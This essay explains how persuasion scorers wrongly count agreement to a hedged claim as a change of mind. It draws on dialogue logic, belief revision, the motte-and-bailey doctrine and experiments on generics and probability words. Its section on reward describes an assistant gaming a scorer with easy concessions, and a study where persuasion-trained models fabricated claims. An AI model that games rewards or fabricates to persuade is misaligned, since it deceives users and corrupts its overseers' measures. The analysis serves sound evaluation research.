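# When Agreement to a Weaker Claim Is Counted as a Change of Belief

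## How a person can agree to a weaker claim without changing their mind

People who hold a strong opinion will often grant that it has exceptions, or that they could be wrong, and still hold it exactly as before. Anyone who measures persuasion has to distinguish this kind of agreement from a change of mind. Psychologists face this problem in their experiments, as do developers who train chatbots to persuade, because both rely on a scorer (a person, program or language model) to record whether a belief changed. If the scorer treats agreeing to a weaker claim as giving up a stronger one, it will report changes of mind that never happened.

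In an invented dialogue, a user tells an AI assistant, "Remote work makes teams less productive." The assistant asks, "Would you agree that in some cases remote teams do just as well?" The user says yes, and the scorer writes "abandoned original position".

Nothing in the exchange supports that entry. Plenty of people who think remote work hurts productivity could have named a remote team that does fine before the assistant asked. The user's opening sentence, at the strength they meant it, is the original claim. An opposing claim is one they could not accept without giving up the original, such as "remote work does not make teams less productive". The assistant never put that to them. It offered a weakened restatement, a sentence that resembles the opposing claim but is weaker. The hedge, or weakening phrase, is "in some cases".

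### What the yes adds and what it removes

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two statements are compatible if both can be true. In a company with 100 remote teams, 80 might get less done than they would in an office and 20 just as much. Most people would call "remote work makes teams less productive" true of that company, and "in some cases remote teams do just as well" is also true of it, so the two are compatible. The second sentence, which the user accepted, does not entail the opposing claim, because that claim is false of this company.

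(This reads "just as well" as "as well as the same teams would do in an office". If it means "as well as a typical office team", even a user who thinks every single team loses by going remote can say yes, because a strong team can lose something and still keep up.)

A concession is agreement to a statement put forward by the other side, while a retraction is the withdrawal of something one had asserted. Formal models of argument record the two differently. In the systems Prakken reviews in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, each speaker has a set of commitments C, the points of view they have publicly declared. Conceding a statement φ changes C to C ∪ {φ}, which removes nothing, and retracting φ changes C to C − {φ}. The user's set initially contained "remote work makes teams less productive". Saying yes added "in some cases remote teams do just as well" and left the original claim in the set.

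In Prakken's running example, two people argue about a car. Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga concedes that it has an airbag but denies that the car is safe, citing newspaper reports of airbags that went off without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers say so, but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then brings up the car's high top speed, and only then does Paul retract his claim that the car is safe. A scorer like the one in the invented dialogue would have recorded Olga as persuaded when she conceded the airbag, just before she contradicted Paul. The rules for what Prakken calls pure persuasion avoid this error because the winner depends on whether the speakers are still committed to the disputed sentence itself.

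Conceding a statement also commits a speaker to less than asserting it. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, defines an assertion as a statement its speaker must defend if challenged. A speaker who merely concedes a statement lets the other side use it in an argument but has no duty to defend it. In one of his examples, Olga concedes, at Peter's request, that the almanac is right about the weather, and Peter then demands to know why she thinks so. Krabbe treats the demand as a subtle straw man, since Olga never agreed to defend the almanac. Likewise, the user in the remote-work dialogue has not agreed to show that any remote team does well, let alone that remote work is harmless.

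People can even withdraw a reason without giving up their main claim. In another example from Krabbe's paper, Peter says the fine skating weather is holding because the almanac says so. When Olga doubts the almanac, he drops that reason and cites the weather reports instead, keeping his thesis. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of chatbots that argue against conspiracy theories, notes that apparent change measured in its field could likewise be a narrow concession about particular reasons.

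Concessions can still help the side that wins them. Under Krabbe's rules, someone who concedes every premise of an argument, including the unstated ones, has to accept the conclusion or take a premise back. The assistant could have built on the user's agreement by arguing that the teams that keep pace do so through habits any team can adopt, and that the losses elsewhere come from bad management and would also occur in an office. A user who granted all of that would be under pressure to change their mind. But the scorer recorded a change of belief before the assistant had made any such argument.

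Stopping early is also risky because a speaker may back down from a claim and later return to it. *Concession and reassertion* (Lindström and Londen, 2013) describes this pattern in ordinary conversation. A scorer that stops reading after the speaker backs down records the retreat and misses the return.

Belief revision is a change in what a person believes or in how confident they are of it. It differs from both concession and retraction because commitments are public and beliefs are not. Prakken's framework assumes no link between commitments and beliefs. A user who is tired of the conversation may say "fine, I was wrong" without changing their belief, so even an outright retraction is only evidence of a revised belief, though much better evidence than a concession.

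For beliefs themselves there is a standard formal model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) sets it out. The model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences K that already includes everything that follows logically from its members. Expansion, written K + p, adds a sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p. Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever has to go to keep the set consistent, which the model defines as first contracting by the negation of p and then adding p:

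K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

One of the model's postulates, Vacuity, applies when the person did not already believe ¬p. Then K ∗ p is K + p, and the person keeps all their old beliefs.

Let p be "some remote teams do just as well". If the user already believed p, K + p is the same set as K, and saying yes changed none of their beliefs. If they had no view on p and the question persuaded them of it, they gained a belief and still hold their original claim. They have to give up a belief to accept p only if they believed ¬p, that no remote team does just as well. The scorer's entry assumes this last case, but nothing in the transcript makes it more likely than the other two.

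The model treats a sentence as either believed or not, with no degrees, and K contains what a person is committed to believing, including consequences they may never have considered. A real user might hear the question, think of three good remote teams for the first time, and drop from 90% sure of the original claim to 80%. A scorer ought to catch this belief revision, but can't detect it from the yes, since a user who stayed at 90% would have given the same answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) deals with the difference by recording both whether each participant switched stance and how far their belief moved towards or away from the AI's stance, on a scale from −100 to +100. It gives "flip" and "weakening" separate categories.

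### Two routes to the error

The scorer's mistake in the dialogue came from a hedged version of the opposing claim. The user would have rejected the claim that remote teams do just as well, but the assistant hedged it until the user could accept it. Adding "possibly" has the same effect as adding "in some cases". Suppose the assistant had asked whether it's possible that remote work does no harm. If the user's credence in the original claim (their confidence in it, from 0 to 1) is 0.9, they have 0.1 left for its being false, and even a small part of that is enough to call harmless remote work possible. A user at 0.99 can also say yes, and so can a user at 0.3, who never believed the claim very much. Because the answer is consistent with almost any credence short of certainty, the scorer learns almost nothing from it about the user's actual credence.

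A hedged reply is sometimes a real retraction, as in an example from Krabbe. Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." Taken literally, his answer is compatible with thinking that the weather will probably hold. Krabbe still counts it as a retraction, which seems right, because Olga had challenged the claim and Peter offered no defense of it. The remote-work user faced no such challenge; the assistant chose a weaker claim and asked the user to agree to it.

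A person can also agree to a weaker claim because their original claim already entails it. Suppose a user says that most remote teams lose productivity. The assistant asks, "So you think some teams lose productivity?" and the user agrees. The scorer counts this as a retreat because the new claim is weaker than the original. But "most" entails "some", so the weaker claim was in the user's belief set K from the start, and agreeing to it could not have changed their beliefs even in principle.

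Agreeing to "only some" would count as a retreat. Listeners often hear "some" as "only some", and a scorer may do so in good faith. But that inference depends on the speaker having chosen "some" when a stronger word was available. In this exchange the assistant chose the word, and the user merely did not deny something they believed.

An assistant could get the same person to agree to weaker claims on both sides of a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* classes "Some S is P" and "Some S is not P" as subcontraries, which means that both can be true at once. A user can therefore agree that some remote teams lose productivity and that some do not. The scorer would then record two changes of belief, although the user has not changed their mind.

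### How strongly the user meant it

The argument so far assumes that the user's opening sentence leaves room for exceptions, but it may not. "Every S is P" and "Some S is not P" are contradictories in the same scheme, so exactly one of them is true. A user who meant "every remote team does worse" cannot accept that some do just as well and still hold the original claim.

Krabbe gives a dialogue in which a man says that he never answers a question. His questioner asks whether that was his answer, gets him to admit that it was, and points out that he has therefore answered one. "Well, sometimes," the man says. Krabbe counts this as a loss for the man, because his thesis was universal and one counterexample refuted it. If he had claimed that he rarely answers questions, he could have made the same admission without giving up his claim.

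Even a user who meant "every" may have revised their belief only slightly. They thought all of 100 remote teams did worse, and now perhaps they think 97 do. They can accept an exception and still believe that nearly every remote team does worse. The guiding idea of the formal model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. The user has abandoned the universal claim, but "Abandoned original position" describes them poorly, because they will still argue against remote work much as before.

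The user said "Remote work makes teams less productive", without "every". This is a generic statement, a general claim with no stated quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, such statements are not equivalent to "all", "most" or "some", and the number of exceptions they tolerate varies widely. "Ravens are black" is true despite a few white ravens, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females do. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" when about one tick in a hundred carries it, but reject "humans are right-handed" when more than nine in ten are. One family of theories holds that a generic means "sufficiently many" members of a kind have the property, but Cohen (2022) points out in *Genericity* that it is hard to specify how many that is.

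The table sets four things the user might have meant against the assistant's question and against a harder question that it could have asked.

| What the user meant | "Some remote teams do just as well" | "Most remote teams do just as well" |
|---|---|---|
| Every remote team does worse | Contradicts it | Contradicts it |
| Most remote teams do worse | Compatible | Contradicts it |
| Remote teams do worse on average | Compatible | Compatible, if the rest do badly enough |
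| The generic statement, with no quantity in mind | Compatible | Unclear without asking the user |

Average output can fall when teams go remote even if most teams do just as well. Suppose ten teams start with equal output, and after going remote, six lose nothing and four lose 20%. The average loss is 8%. A user who cares about the company's total output can therefore agree that most teams do just as well remotely and still want everyone back in the office.

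People who say flatly that remote work makes teams less productive often sound as though they allow no exceptions. Getting them to say "not always" changes their belief if they meant "every team". But the scorer cannot tell this from their agreement, because a user who meant "most teams" would give the same answer. Someone has to ask what the user means before the argument starts. Asking early also guards against a user who makes a bold claim and then insists under pressure that they only ever meant a mild one, a move the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte and bailey.

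### Why easy concessions pay

The error does more damage when the scorer's verdicts are used to reward the assistant. Suppose, with made-up figures, that nine in ten people who think remote work lowers productivity will say yes to the "in some cases" question, while a well-researched argument gets one in ten to give the claim up. If the scorer logs both results as a change of mind, the easy question receives nine times as much reward per conversation, though it takes only one line and no evidence. Reinforcement learning makes a model's rewarded outputs more frequent, so it would be expected to favour the easy question, although this is an inference from how such a reward works. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical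 London criminal cases and, apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, rewarded them only for raising a simulated juror's stated probability of conviction. With a stubborn juror, the smaller of their two main models raised its average gain from 0.49 to 0.86, and the number of claims it fabricated rose from about one per case to more than six. Honest strategies such as logical appeals were also associated with larger gains, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrication, so training could settle on whatever was easiest to find. The parallel with the remote-work assistant is loose, because the juror was a language model and reported a probability for the disputed verdict. Its agreement to a weaker statement would have brought the prosecutor no reward unless that probability rose. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) likewise bases its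 reward on a separate probe of the persuaded party's beliefs rather than on the visible reply, a check that is missing when an assistant is rewarded for the visible yes.

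## Shackel's motte-and-bailey doctrine

In the remote-work dialogue, a weak claim replaced a strong one, and the assistant got credit for the strong one. Philosophers have paid more attention to this swap when people use it to defend their own views. Its best-known name, the motte-and-bailey doctrine, comes from Nicholas Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), a polemic against writers who, as he reads them, deny that rationality is an objective constraint on anyone.

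A motte-and-bailey castle is a stone tower on a mound (the motte), surrounded by land (the bailey) that is enclosed by a ditch or similar barrier. People want to live in the bailey, but the barrier holds off only small attacks. When a large force arrives, they retreat to the motte, which is dark and damp but very hard to capture, and they return to the bailey when the attackers give up. In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a claim that its proponents want to hold but can't defend for long, and the motte is a claim they can easily defend but don't much care about. Shackel says a motte-and-bailey doctrine survives only because its proponents keep moving between the two.

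### Foucault on truth

One of Shackel's main examples is the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth "is already power" and that the political question is "truth itself". These claims are startling if "truth" has its ordinary meaning. But in the same text, Foucault defines truth as a system of ordered procedures for producing, regulating and circulating statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with this definition in each of the startling passages. They then become observations about how social institutions produce statements, and he finds them true but rather dull.

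A defender might say that Foucault was not redefining a word but proposing a theory of truth. Shackel shortens that theory to "a statement is true if and only if it is socially manufactured" and tests it against a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski. Any theory of truth has to agree that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and the same for every other sentence. Shackel sets his argument in the year 0:

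1. "The sun revolves around the earth" is a socially manufactured belief.
2. By the theory, "the sun revolves around the earth" is therefore true.
3. By Tarski's condition, the sun therefore revolves around the earth.

The same three steps would establish any falsehood that a society manufactured, so the theory is false. The "if and only if" sentence is Shackel's paraphrase, and a reader who thinks Foucault was only describing institutions will reject it. But that reader is defending the motte and has given up the claims about truth that made the passages exciting.

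### Troll's Truisms

The simplest doctrines of this kind consist of one sentence. Shackel calls a mildly ambiguous statement a Troll's Truism if people can hear it as an exciting falsehood and defend it as a trivial truth. In a 2014 post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford philosophy blog, he gives the example "morality is socially constructed". It sounds like radical relativism about right and wrong until the speaker explains that by "morality" they mean people's beliefs about right and wrong. Those beliefs are socially constructed in some sense, if only because people acquire many of them through language.

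The assistant's question about remote work is not a Troll's Truism, because "in some cases remote teams do just as well" is hard to read as an exciting claim. The ambiguity arises if a scorer drops "in some cases" and records the answer as "user agrees that remote teams do just as well". That record is true if "remote teams" means some remote teams, and false if it means remote teams in general. Later readers will probably take it the second way and mistake a trivial admission for a dramatic change of mind.

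### Doctrine, fallacy and revision

By 2014 some people were calling the motte and bailey a fallacy, and others were calling it strategic equivocation. Shackel rejected both labels in the Practical Ethics post. The motte and bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of propositions, so it can't be a fallacy, which is an invalid argument. Equivocation means giving one term different meanings where it should keep the same one. A Troll's Truism depends on that, but a speaker can also retreat by asserting a different sentence in which every word keeps its usual meaning.

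He does think such a doctrine makes fallacies easy to commit. The crudest is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which someone offers an argument for the modest claim as if it supported the bold one. The scorer in the remote-work dialogue makes the same error about agreement. The user accepted that some remote teams do just as well, and the scorer counted this as accepting that remote work does no harm.

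Boudry (2011), in *Here be Dragons*, quotes the philosopher André Kukla's names for two ways of switching between weak and strong claims. In a "switcheroo", someone argues for a weak version of a hypothesis and then pretends to have established a strong one. In a "reverse switcheroo", someone puts forward the strong version, runs into trouble and pretends to have meant the weak one all along. The remote-work scorer commits a switcheroo by counting the user's agreement to a weak claim as agreement to a strong one. Most discussion of the motte and bailey concerns the reverse switcheroo.

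Boudry, who published a version of the same chapter with Johan Braeckman, calls the retreat a "deflationary revision". Jehovah's Witnesses had expected the Second Coming in 1873–74. When it did not visibly occur, they argued that Christ had returned as predicted, but as an invisible spirit. Freud held that repressed libido lay at the root of all neuroses, and by libido he plainly meant sexual desire. After the war neuroses of the First World War, he could maintain this claim about all neuroses only by stretching "libido" to cover a general kind of self-love.

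A scorer that measures belief change by comparing sentences could miss the change in the Freud case. Freud could have repeated "repressed libido lies at the root of all neuroses" before and after the war, even though he meant a weaker claim by it afterward. In the remote-work dialogue, the scorer makes the opposite error and reports a change that never happened.

A deflationary revision can be permanent, with no return to the bailey. Boudry's example of a retreat followed by a return is the biochemist Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design. Behe calls a system irreducibly complex if it stops working when any one part is missing, and argues that natural selection could not have built such a system because its precursors would not have functioned. Critics answer that evolution often takes indirect routes and reuses parts that once did other jobs. According to Boudry, Behe then falls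 back on the claim that some biological systems break down when they lose a part, which nobody disputes, but later goes back to using the concept as though it were a serious problem for evolutionary theory.

Scott Alexander helped popularise the idea in 2014 with *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. In his version, the speaker makes a bold statement, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, insists that was what they meant all along, and returns to the bold statement once the argument is over. One of his examples is a religious group that normally talks about a God who parts seas and heals the sick. When atheists object, the group says "God" is just another name for the beauty and order of the universe.

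Another of Alexander's examples is closer to the remote-work dialogue. Critics of the rationalist community, an online movement he belongs to, complain that it defines rationality as whatever helps people achieve their goals, which nobody can object to. But once someone agrees that more rationality is good, the critics say, rationalists suggest that they have also agreed that everyone should learn more Bayesian statistics. The questioner enlarges the concession after the listener has made it, which is also how the remote-work user was said to have "abandoned" a position.

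Alexander says the trick works because people tend to argue about vague collections of ideas instead of specific propositions. If the specific question is "Does quackery cure cancer?", someone who answers that patients need hope has obviously changed the subject. The change is much harder to spot if the question is "Is quackery okay?"

### Three objections

Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric, thought Shackel was doing something similar to what he accused others of. *Commentary on Shackel* (Harris, 2003) replies to an earlier conference paper, "Two Rhetorical Manoeuvres", and so predates the 2005 article. In a passage that Jamal (2023) quotes on a philosophy forum, in *The motte-and-bailey fallacy*, Harris calls Shackel "just as guilty of avoiding a true fight". He says Shackel retreats to his siege engine as the postmodernists retreat to their mottes. Jamal takes this as a complaint about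 charity. A critic may attack a straw man by wrongly assuming that a speaker meant the bold claim, and then treat the speaker's correction as a dishonest retreat.

One of Shackel's examples is open to this objection. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal revealed that an article he had published in a cultural studies journal was a parody of postmodernist writing. The literary scholar Stanley Fish responded that sociologists of science of course believe in a real world, and hold only that people construct the vocabularies they use to describe it. Shackel presents this as a beautiful example of retreating to a trivial truth. But his quotation for the bold claim, that there is no world independent of human beings, comes from Sokal's parody. To show that Fish or the sociologists had retreated, Shackel would need to quote them making the bold claim.

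The best reply to Harris is to accept that requirement. A critic should show that the same speaker made both claims and used the bold one to support something the modest one could not. Boudry comes much closer to this with Behe, because he quotes the strong claim from Behe's book and names the conclusion Behe drew from it. Harris's objection therefore applies to careless diagnoses but does not refute the concept.

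A scorer can overstate the original claim as well as the concession. Suppose it stores "Remote work makes teams less productive" as "every remote team is less productive". If the user later remarks that obviously not every team suffers, the scorer records a retreat to a weaker claim. But the user never said that every team suffers, so they have corrected the scorer's version of the claim without narrowing their own.

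Another complaint is that the bold claim and the modest claim often come from different people, so it is unfair to accuse either of switching. Shackel replies on Practical Ethics that this would be a good defence against a charge of fallacy, which has to be made against a single argument. He is describing a doctrine, which can have many adherents, and some may advance the bailey while others protect them by defending the motte.

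The reply works as long as the people really do share a doctrine. If one manager thinks remote work harms every team and another thinks it harms only new hires, they disagree, even if both call themselves critics of remote work. The charge becomes fair if the first manager, when asked for evidence, cites the second's figures on new hires and then goes back to talking about every team. This doesn't help a scorer, whose entry concerns one person, because a colleague's milder opinion is no evidence that the user's has softened.

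The concept is hardest to apply when someone narrows a claim honestly. A person who hears a good counterexample and retreats to a weaker claim has responded to argument as they should, but at that moment they look exactly like someone using the motte to avoid criticism. Shackel's definition separates the two because it requires repeated movement between the bold claim and the weaker one. It therefore excludes a person who retreats and keeps to the weaker claim, as well as one who returns to the bold claim with new evidence and defends it there.

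This answer means that nobody can make the diagnosis from a single exchange. It also makes Shackel's remark that the diagnosis is "invariably fatal" look too strong. If people have defended a claim by dodging, that is a good reason to distrust them, but someone else may be able to defend the same claim directly.

### When the questioner or the scorer makes the swap

The speakers Shackel describes make both claims, and swapping one for the other lets them keep a view they would otherwise have to give up. In the remote-work dialogue, the assistant and the scorer together make the swap, and as a result the user is recorded as giving up a view they still hold.

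A user can also switch between the stronger and weaker claims on their own, as Shackel describes. Someone who says that remote work ruins productivity may insist under questioning that they only meant it doesn't suit everybody, then tell their boss the next morning to end remote work because it ruins productivity. A scorer that reads only the answer under questioning will record this person as holding only the weaker claim.

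If the scorer's verdict is also the assistant's reward, the assistant can get more reward from people with this habit than from people who can be persuaded. A user who really changes their mind about remote work can do so only once, while one who retreats to a weaker claim when challenged and later returns to the stronger one can be counted as changing their mind in every conversation.

### Keeping a record of commitments

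Philosophers who study dialogue can address this problem without guessing at anyone's motives by keeping a running record of each speaker's commitments, like the sets in Prakken's systems. Charles Hamblin called such a record a commitment store in *Fallacies* (1970), and Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe built on his work in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). According to Agent Communications Vault's *Commitment in Dialogue*, a set of notes on their book, a move can add, retract or qualify an entry in the store.

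Because every participant has a separate store, nobody can attribute one person's modest claim to someone else. The stores also need to distinguish kinds of commitment. Krabbe, whose paper on retraction expands on the book, argues that the rules for retracting a claim should depend on whether the speaker asserted it or merely conceded it.

The table gives a simplified record of this sort for the remote-work user. R is the original claim, "remote work makes teams less productive", and S is "in some cases remote teams do just as well". The invented dialogue ended at move 3, and moves 4 to 7 continue it.

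| Move | User's assertions | User's concessions | Retracted at this move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The user states the original claim | R | none | none |
| 2. The assistant asks about "some cases" | R | none | none |
| 3. The user says yes | R | S | none |
| 4. The assistant asks whether the user still holds R | R | S | none |
| 5. The user takes R back | none | S | R |
| 6. The assistant asks what the user's company should do | none | S | none |
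| 7. The user says it should end remote work, because remote work makes teams less productive | R | S | none |

The entry "Abandoned original position" is correct only if R appears in the table's last column. That column is still empty after move 3, so a scorer working from the table could not make the entry until move 5. By move 7 the user is asserting R again and has offered no new argument for it, so a scorer that stopped at move 5 would report a retraction that the user has since undone. One return is not enough to show the systematic movement Shackel means, but a longer record of the same user could.

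The table assumes that R and S are compatible. If the user meant that every remote team does worse, the two contradict each other as soon as the user says yes at move 3, but the user still has not retracted R. The assistant has to point out the contradiction and ask which claim they want to withdraw. They may choose S, saying "Actually, now that I think about it, that team got slower too." A scorer that assumed R had been retracted would be wrong about this user as well.

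A new entry in the store may record a belief the speaker already held. Walton and Krabbe call a speaker's unstated convictions dark-side commitments, and dialogue can reveal them. *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (Walton 1993) lists this among its topics as the maieutic function, from the Greek for midwifery. If the remote-work user already thought that some remote teams do well, move 3 only records that belief for the first time.

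Walton's paper also suggests a way to describe what went wrong in the dialogue. He explains several fallacies as shifts from one type of dialogue to another. In a persuasion dialogue the parties try to resolve a conflict of opinion, and in an information-seeking dialogue one of them finds out what the other knows. "Would you agree that in some cases remote teams do just as well?" works well as a request for information, since the answer tells the assistant where the disagreement starts. The scorer errs by treating the answer as the outcome of a persuasion dialogue that has barely begun.

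Some questions assume a claim, and answering them can add that claim to the speaker's store. Walton opens with "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" Anyone who answers "yes" or "no" admits to having cheated. An assistant could similarly ask the remote-work user, "What made you stop thinking that remote work is bad for teams?" A user who replies "I suppose I've seen a few good teams" has apparently confirmed that they stopped. A careful scorer would record the remark about good teams but would not change the status of R until the user had answered a separate question about it.

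All of this depends on what the scorer writes in the cells. If it enters S as "remote teams do just as well", a program that checks stores for clashes will wrongly report at move 3 that the user has contradicted themselves. The entries have to keep the user's hedges and the hedges in any question the user has said yes to.

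## Experiments on what "possible", "some" and general statements convey

A scorer that keeps every hedge still has to decide what a hedged sentence shows about the user's beliefs. Experiments by psychologists and linguists often find that people take such sentences to mean much more than the minimum needed to make them true. This helps explain the scorer's mistake. The user can agree to a weak sentence because little is needed to make it true, and the scorer can then record the stronger claim a listener would normally take from it.

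That explanation is an inference. The experiments test how people understand sentences, often about things they have no opinion on, such as invented animals. Nobody argued with the participants or recorded whether they had changed their minds, so the experiments can't show how often a scorer misjudges what someone believes.

### Generic statements

A generic statement gives no quantity, so a speaker and a listener can have very different quantities in mind. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) measured this difference with made-up animals in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*. One group of participants read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. Another group learned the percentage (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%) and judged whether the generic was true.

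Participants who read the generic estimated, on average, that about 95% of lorches had purple feathers. Those in the other group called the generic true at an average of about 70%, and some accepted it when only 10% of lorches had purple feathers. In *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics*, Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) found that the average percentage at which people called a generic true was roughly 65%. They found that preschoolers, too, accept generics at a wide range of percentages but take them to cover nearly every member of the kind.

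This gap could mislead a scorer before any argument starts. Suppose a user thinks that 60 of 100 remote teams lose productivity, and says on that basis, "Remote work makes teams less productive." A scorer that interprets the sentence as the lorch participants did will estimate the user's figure at about 95. When the user later mentions that 40 teams do as well as before, the scorer will record a drop from about 95 to 60, although the user believed 60 all along.

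Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, followed up the experiment in four preregistered studies with 665 participants. In the first, they added 100% to the list of percentages and again found a large gap. In the second, about half the participants read about groups of people instead of animals, and the gap was much the same. This makes it more plausible that the finding also applies to claims about teams.

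In their supplement, however, Cella and colleagues report no significant overall gap (p = 0.16) among 101 participants who lacked the "Master" qualification that the recruitment platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk, gives to some workers. The researchers replaced these participants to keep recruitment consistent across studies, but only after seeing that their answers differed, so the result deserves some weight. The gap also depends on the property. Cimpian and colleagues had found limits to it for temporary properties such as muddy feathers.

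They had also found that people accept a generic more readily if the property is dangerous or distinctive. If so, the remote-work user, whose claim is about harm, might have asserted it based on a few bad cases. But Cella and colleagues found no such effect of danger on acceptance. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, did find such an effect in three preregistered experiments, though they concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size.

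### What the averages hide

The 70% figure overstates the lowest percentage at which people will accept a generic. Cimpian and colleagues scored each participant by averaging all the percentages at which they answered "true", so someone who accepts the generic at every level from 10% up scores 50, and someone who accepts it from 50% up scores 70.

Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal argue in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations* that the same method may have hidden a gap for "most". A person who takes "most" to mean "more than half" answers "true" at 70% and 90%, so scores 80. In the original experiment, the average score for "most" was 76.9, and participants who read that most of the animals had a property estimated on average that 78% had it. The two figures are close only because the scoring method put the first one well above 50.

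Reuter and colleagues instead asked participants for the minimum percentage that would make a sentence true, on a scale with steps of 1%. A separate group read the sentence and estimated the percentage. In the first experiment, with 114 participants after exclusions, the estimates were around 10 points higher than the minimums for "some", "most", "usually" and "typically". The difference was not significant for plain generics, but it became significant in a second experiment, with 104 participants, in which the properties were dangerous (for instance, "deadly red feathers").

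Their participants also set a higher minimum for generics than for "most", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that generics need little evidence. But naming a minimum is a different task from judging a sentence. A person might say that at least 80% of lorches must have purple feathers for "Lorches have purple feathers" to be true, yet answer "true" on learning that half of them do. An assistant that asks "Would you agree?" is asking for a judgment, so the original experiment probably better predicts what a user will accept. The newer experiment still gives good reason to doubt that the gap is unique to generics.

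Reuter and colleagues suggest that listeners interpret a sentence by the situations in which people typically use it, which usually involve much more than the bare minimum. They imagine a company that advertises "some of our cereal boxes have a toy" when only 2 boxes in 100,000 do. The company could defend itself in court, because "some" strictly requires only one, but parents would be right to feel misled. The remote-work user answers by the company's standard, so one good remote team is enough for a yes. A scorer that goes by typical use interprets the sentence as the parents did and concludes that the user believes a fair number of remote teams do just as well.

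Tessler and Goodman's 2019 model, as described by Cella and colleagues, aims to explain why people accept generics on so little evidence. In the model, a generic means that the share of members with a property is above some threshold θ. For "most", θ is 50%, but for a generic the listener has to guess θ from what they know about the property, and usually guesses high. A speaker endorses the generic if the true share is closer to what the listener would believe after hearing it than to what the listener believed before.

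"Mosquitoes carry malaria" passes this test even though few mosquitoes do, because the listener would otherwise expect hardly any animal to carry it. By the same reasoning, a user who thinks only a minority of teams suffer might say "remote work makes teams less productive" to someone who expects no loss at all. This user can readily agree that many teams do fine, because the claim never depended on how many did.

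### "Possible", "not certain" and "can"

Strictly speaking, something is possible if its probability is above zero, but people asked to put a number on "possible" usually choose a much higher one. In 1990, Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions of probability. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that they found broad agreement between different populations on most of the expressions, with "possible" the notable exception. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), drawing on their work and a later study, gives a range of 17% to 89% for "possible", with an average of 42%.

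*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) averages values from several studies in a table, and some of those averages appear here, rounded. They are approximate because the averaging gives more weight to prominent studies.

| Expression | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 85% |
| Quite likely | 72% |
| Somewhat likely | 59% |
| Possible | 46% |
| Not likely | 21% |
| Barely possible | 13% |

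A scorer can't convert a user's words into probabilities just by looking them up in a table like this. A manager might say that remote work very likely hurts productivity, and add that it's possible it doesn't. The remarks are consistent, and many careful people talk this way. But the table would assign 85% to the first and 46% to the second. These add up to 131%, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 100%.

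Suppose the remote-work user is 90% sure of the original claim and agrees that it's possible remote work does no harm. Their credence that it does no harm is at most 10%. A scorer that uses 46% instead will put their credence in the original claim at 54% or less, and will record a fall of at least 36 points even though their credence hasn't changed.

"Not certain" can lead to the same error. *A pragmatic view of verbal probabilities* (2013) reports that people on average take it to mean a 40–50% probability, about the same as "possible". A user who is 95% sure that remote work hurts productivity is, strictly, not certain. If the assistant asks, "So you're not certain that remote work hurts productivity?", an honest user has to agree, and a scorer that uses the average interpretation will record that their confidence fell by roughly half.

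The average reading also varies with the event described. Studies reviewed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* found that people take the same expression to mean a higher probability when the event is common. When researchers held the base rate fixed, people also gave higher figures for events with more serious consequences. A scorer with similar tendencies might take "it's possible that going remote will wreck a team" to express more confidence than "it's possible that going remote will annoy a team", even if the user thinks the two equally likely.

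In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková described a sample of laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked which duration was "certain" and which was "possible". Speakers associated "certain" with low values and "possible" with high or maximal ones, even though a battery is unlikely to last that long.

"Can" seems to work similarly. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, studied how speakers use statements about what can or will happen and how listeners understand them. They concluded that predictions of what can happen describe extreme outcomes, yet people think these outcomes are probable.

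The assistant could exploit this by asking, "Can a remote team do as well as one in an office?" A user who thinks of the best remote team they have worked with will say yes. The scorer would then be wrong to take that answer, which is about an exceptional team, as a description of how remote teams usually do.

However, "can" doesn't imply a fixed frequency. In *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkuková and Teigen ran five experiments in which participants read statements about what cosmetics, drugs and other products can or will do, then estimated how often those effects occur. When told that an effect "can" happen, participants gave higher estimates for negative side effects than for positive intended effects. A scorer therefore can't correct for "can" by subtracting the same amount every time.

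Readers don't ignore hedges altogether. *Generics in science communication* reports that, overall, laypeople and scientists rated scientific conclusions written as generics as more generalizable than those written in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". People can evidently tell "remote work might lower productivity" from "remote work lowers productivity" when they see the hedge.

### From "some" to "not all"

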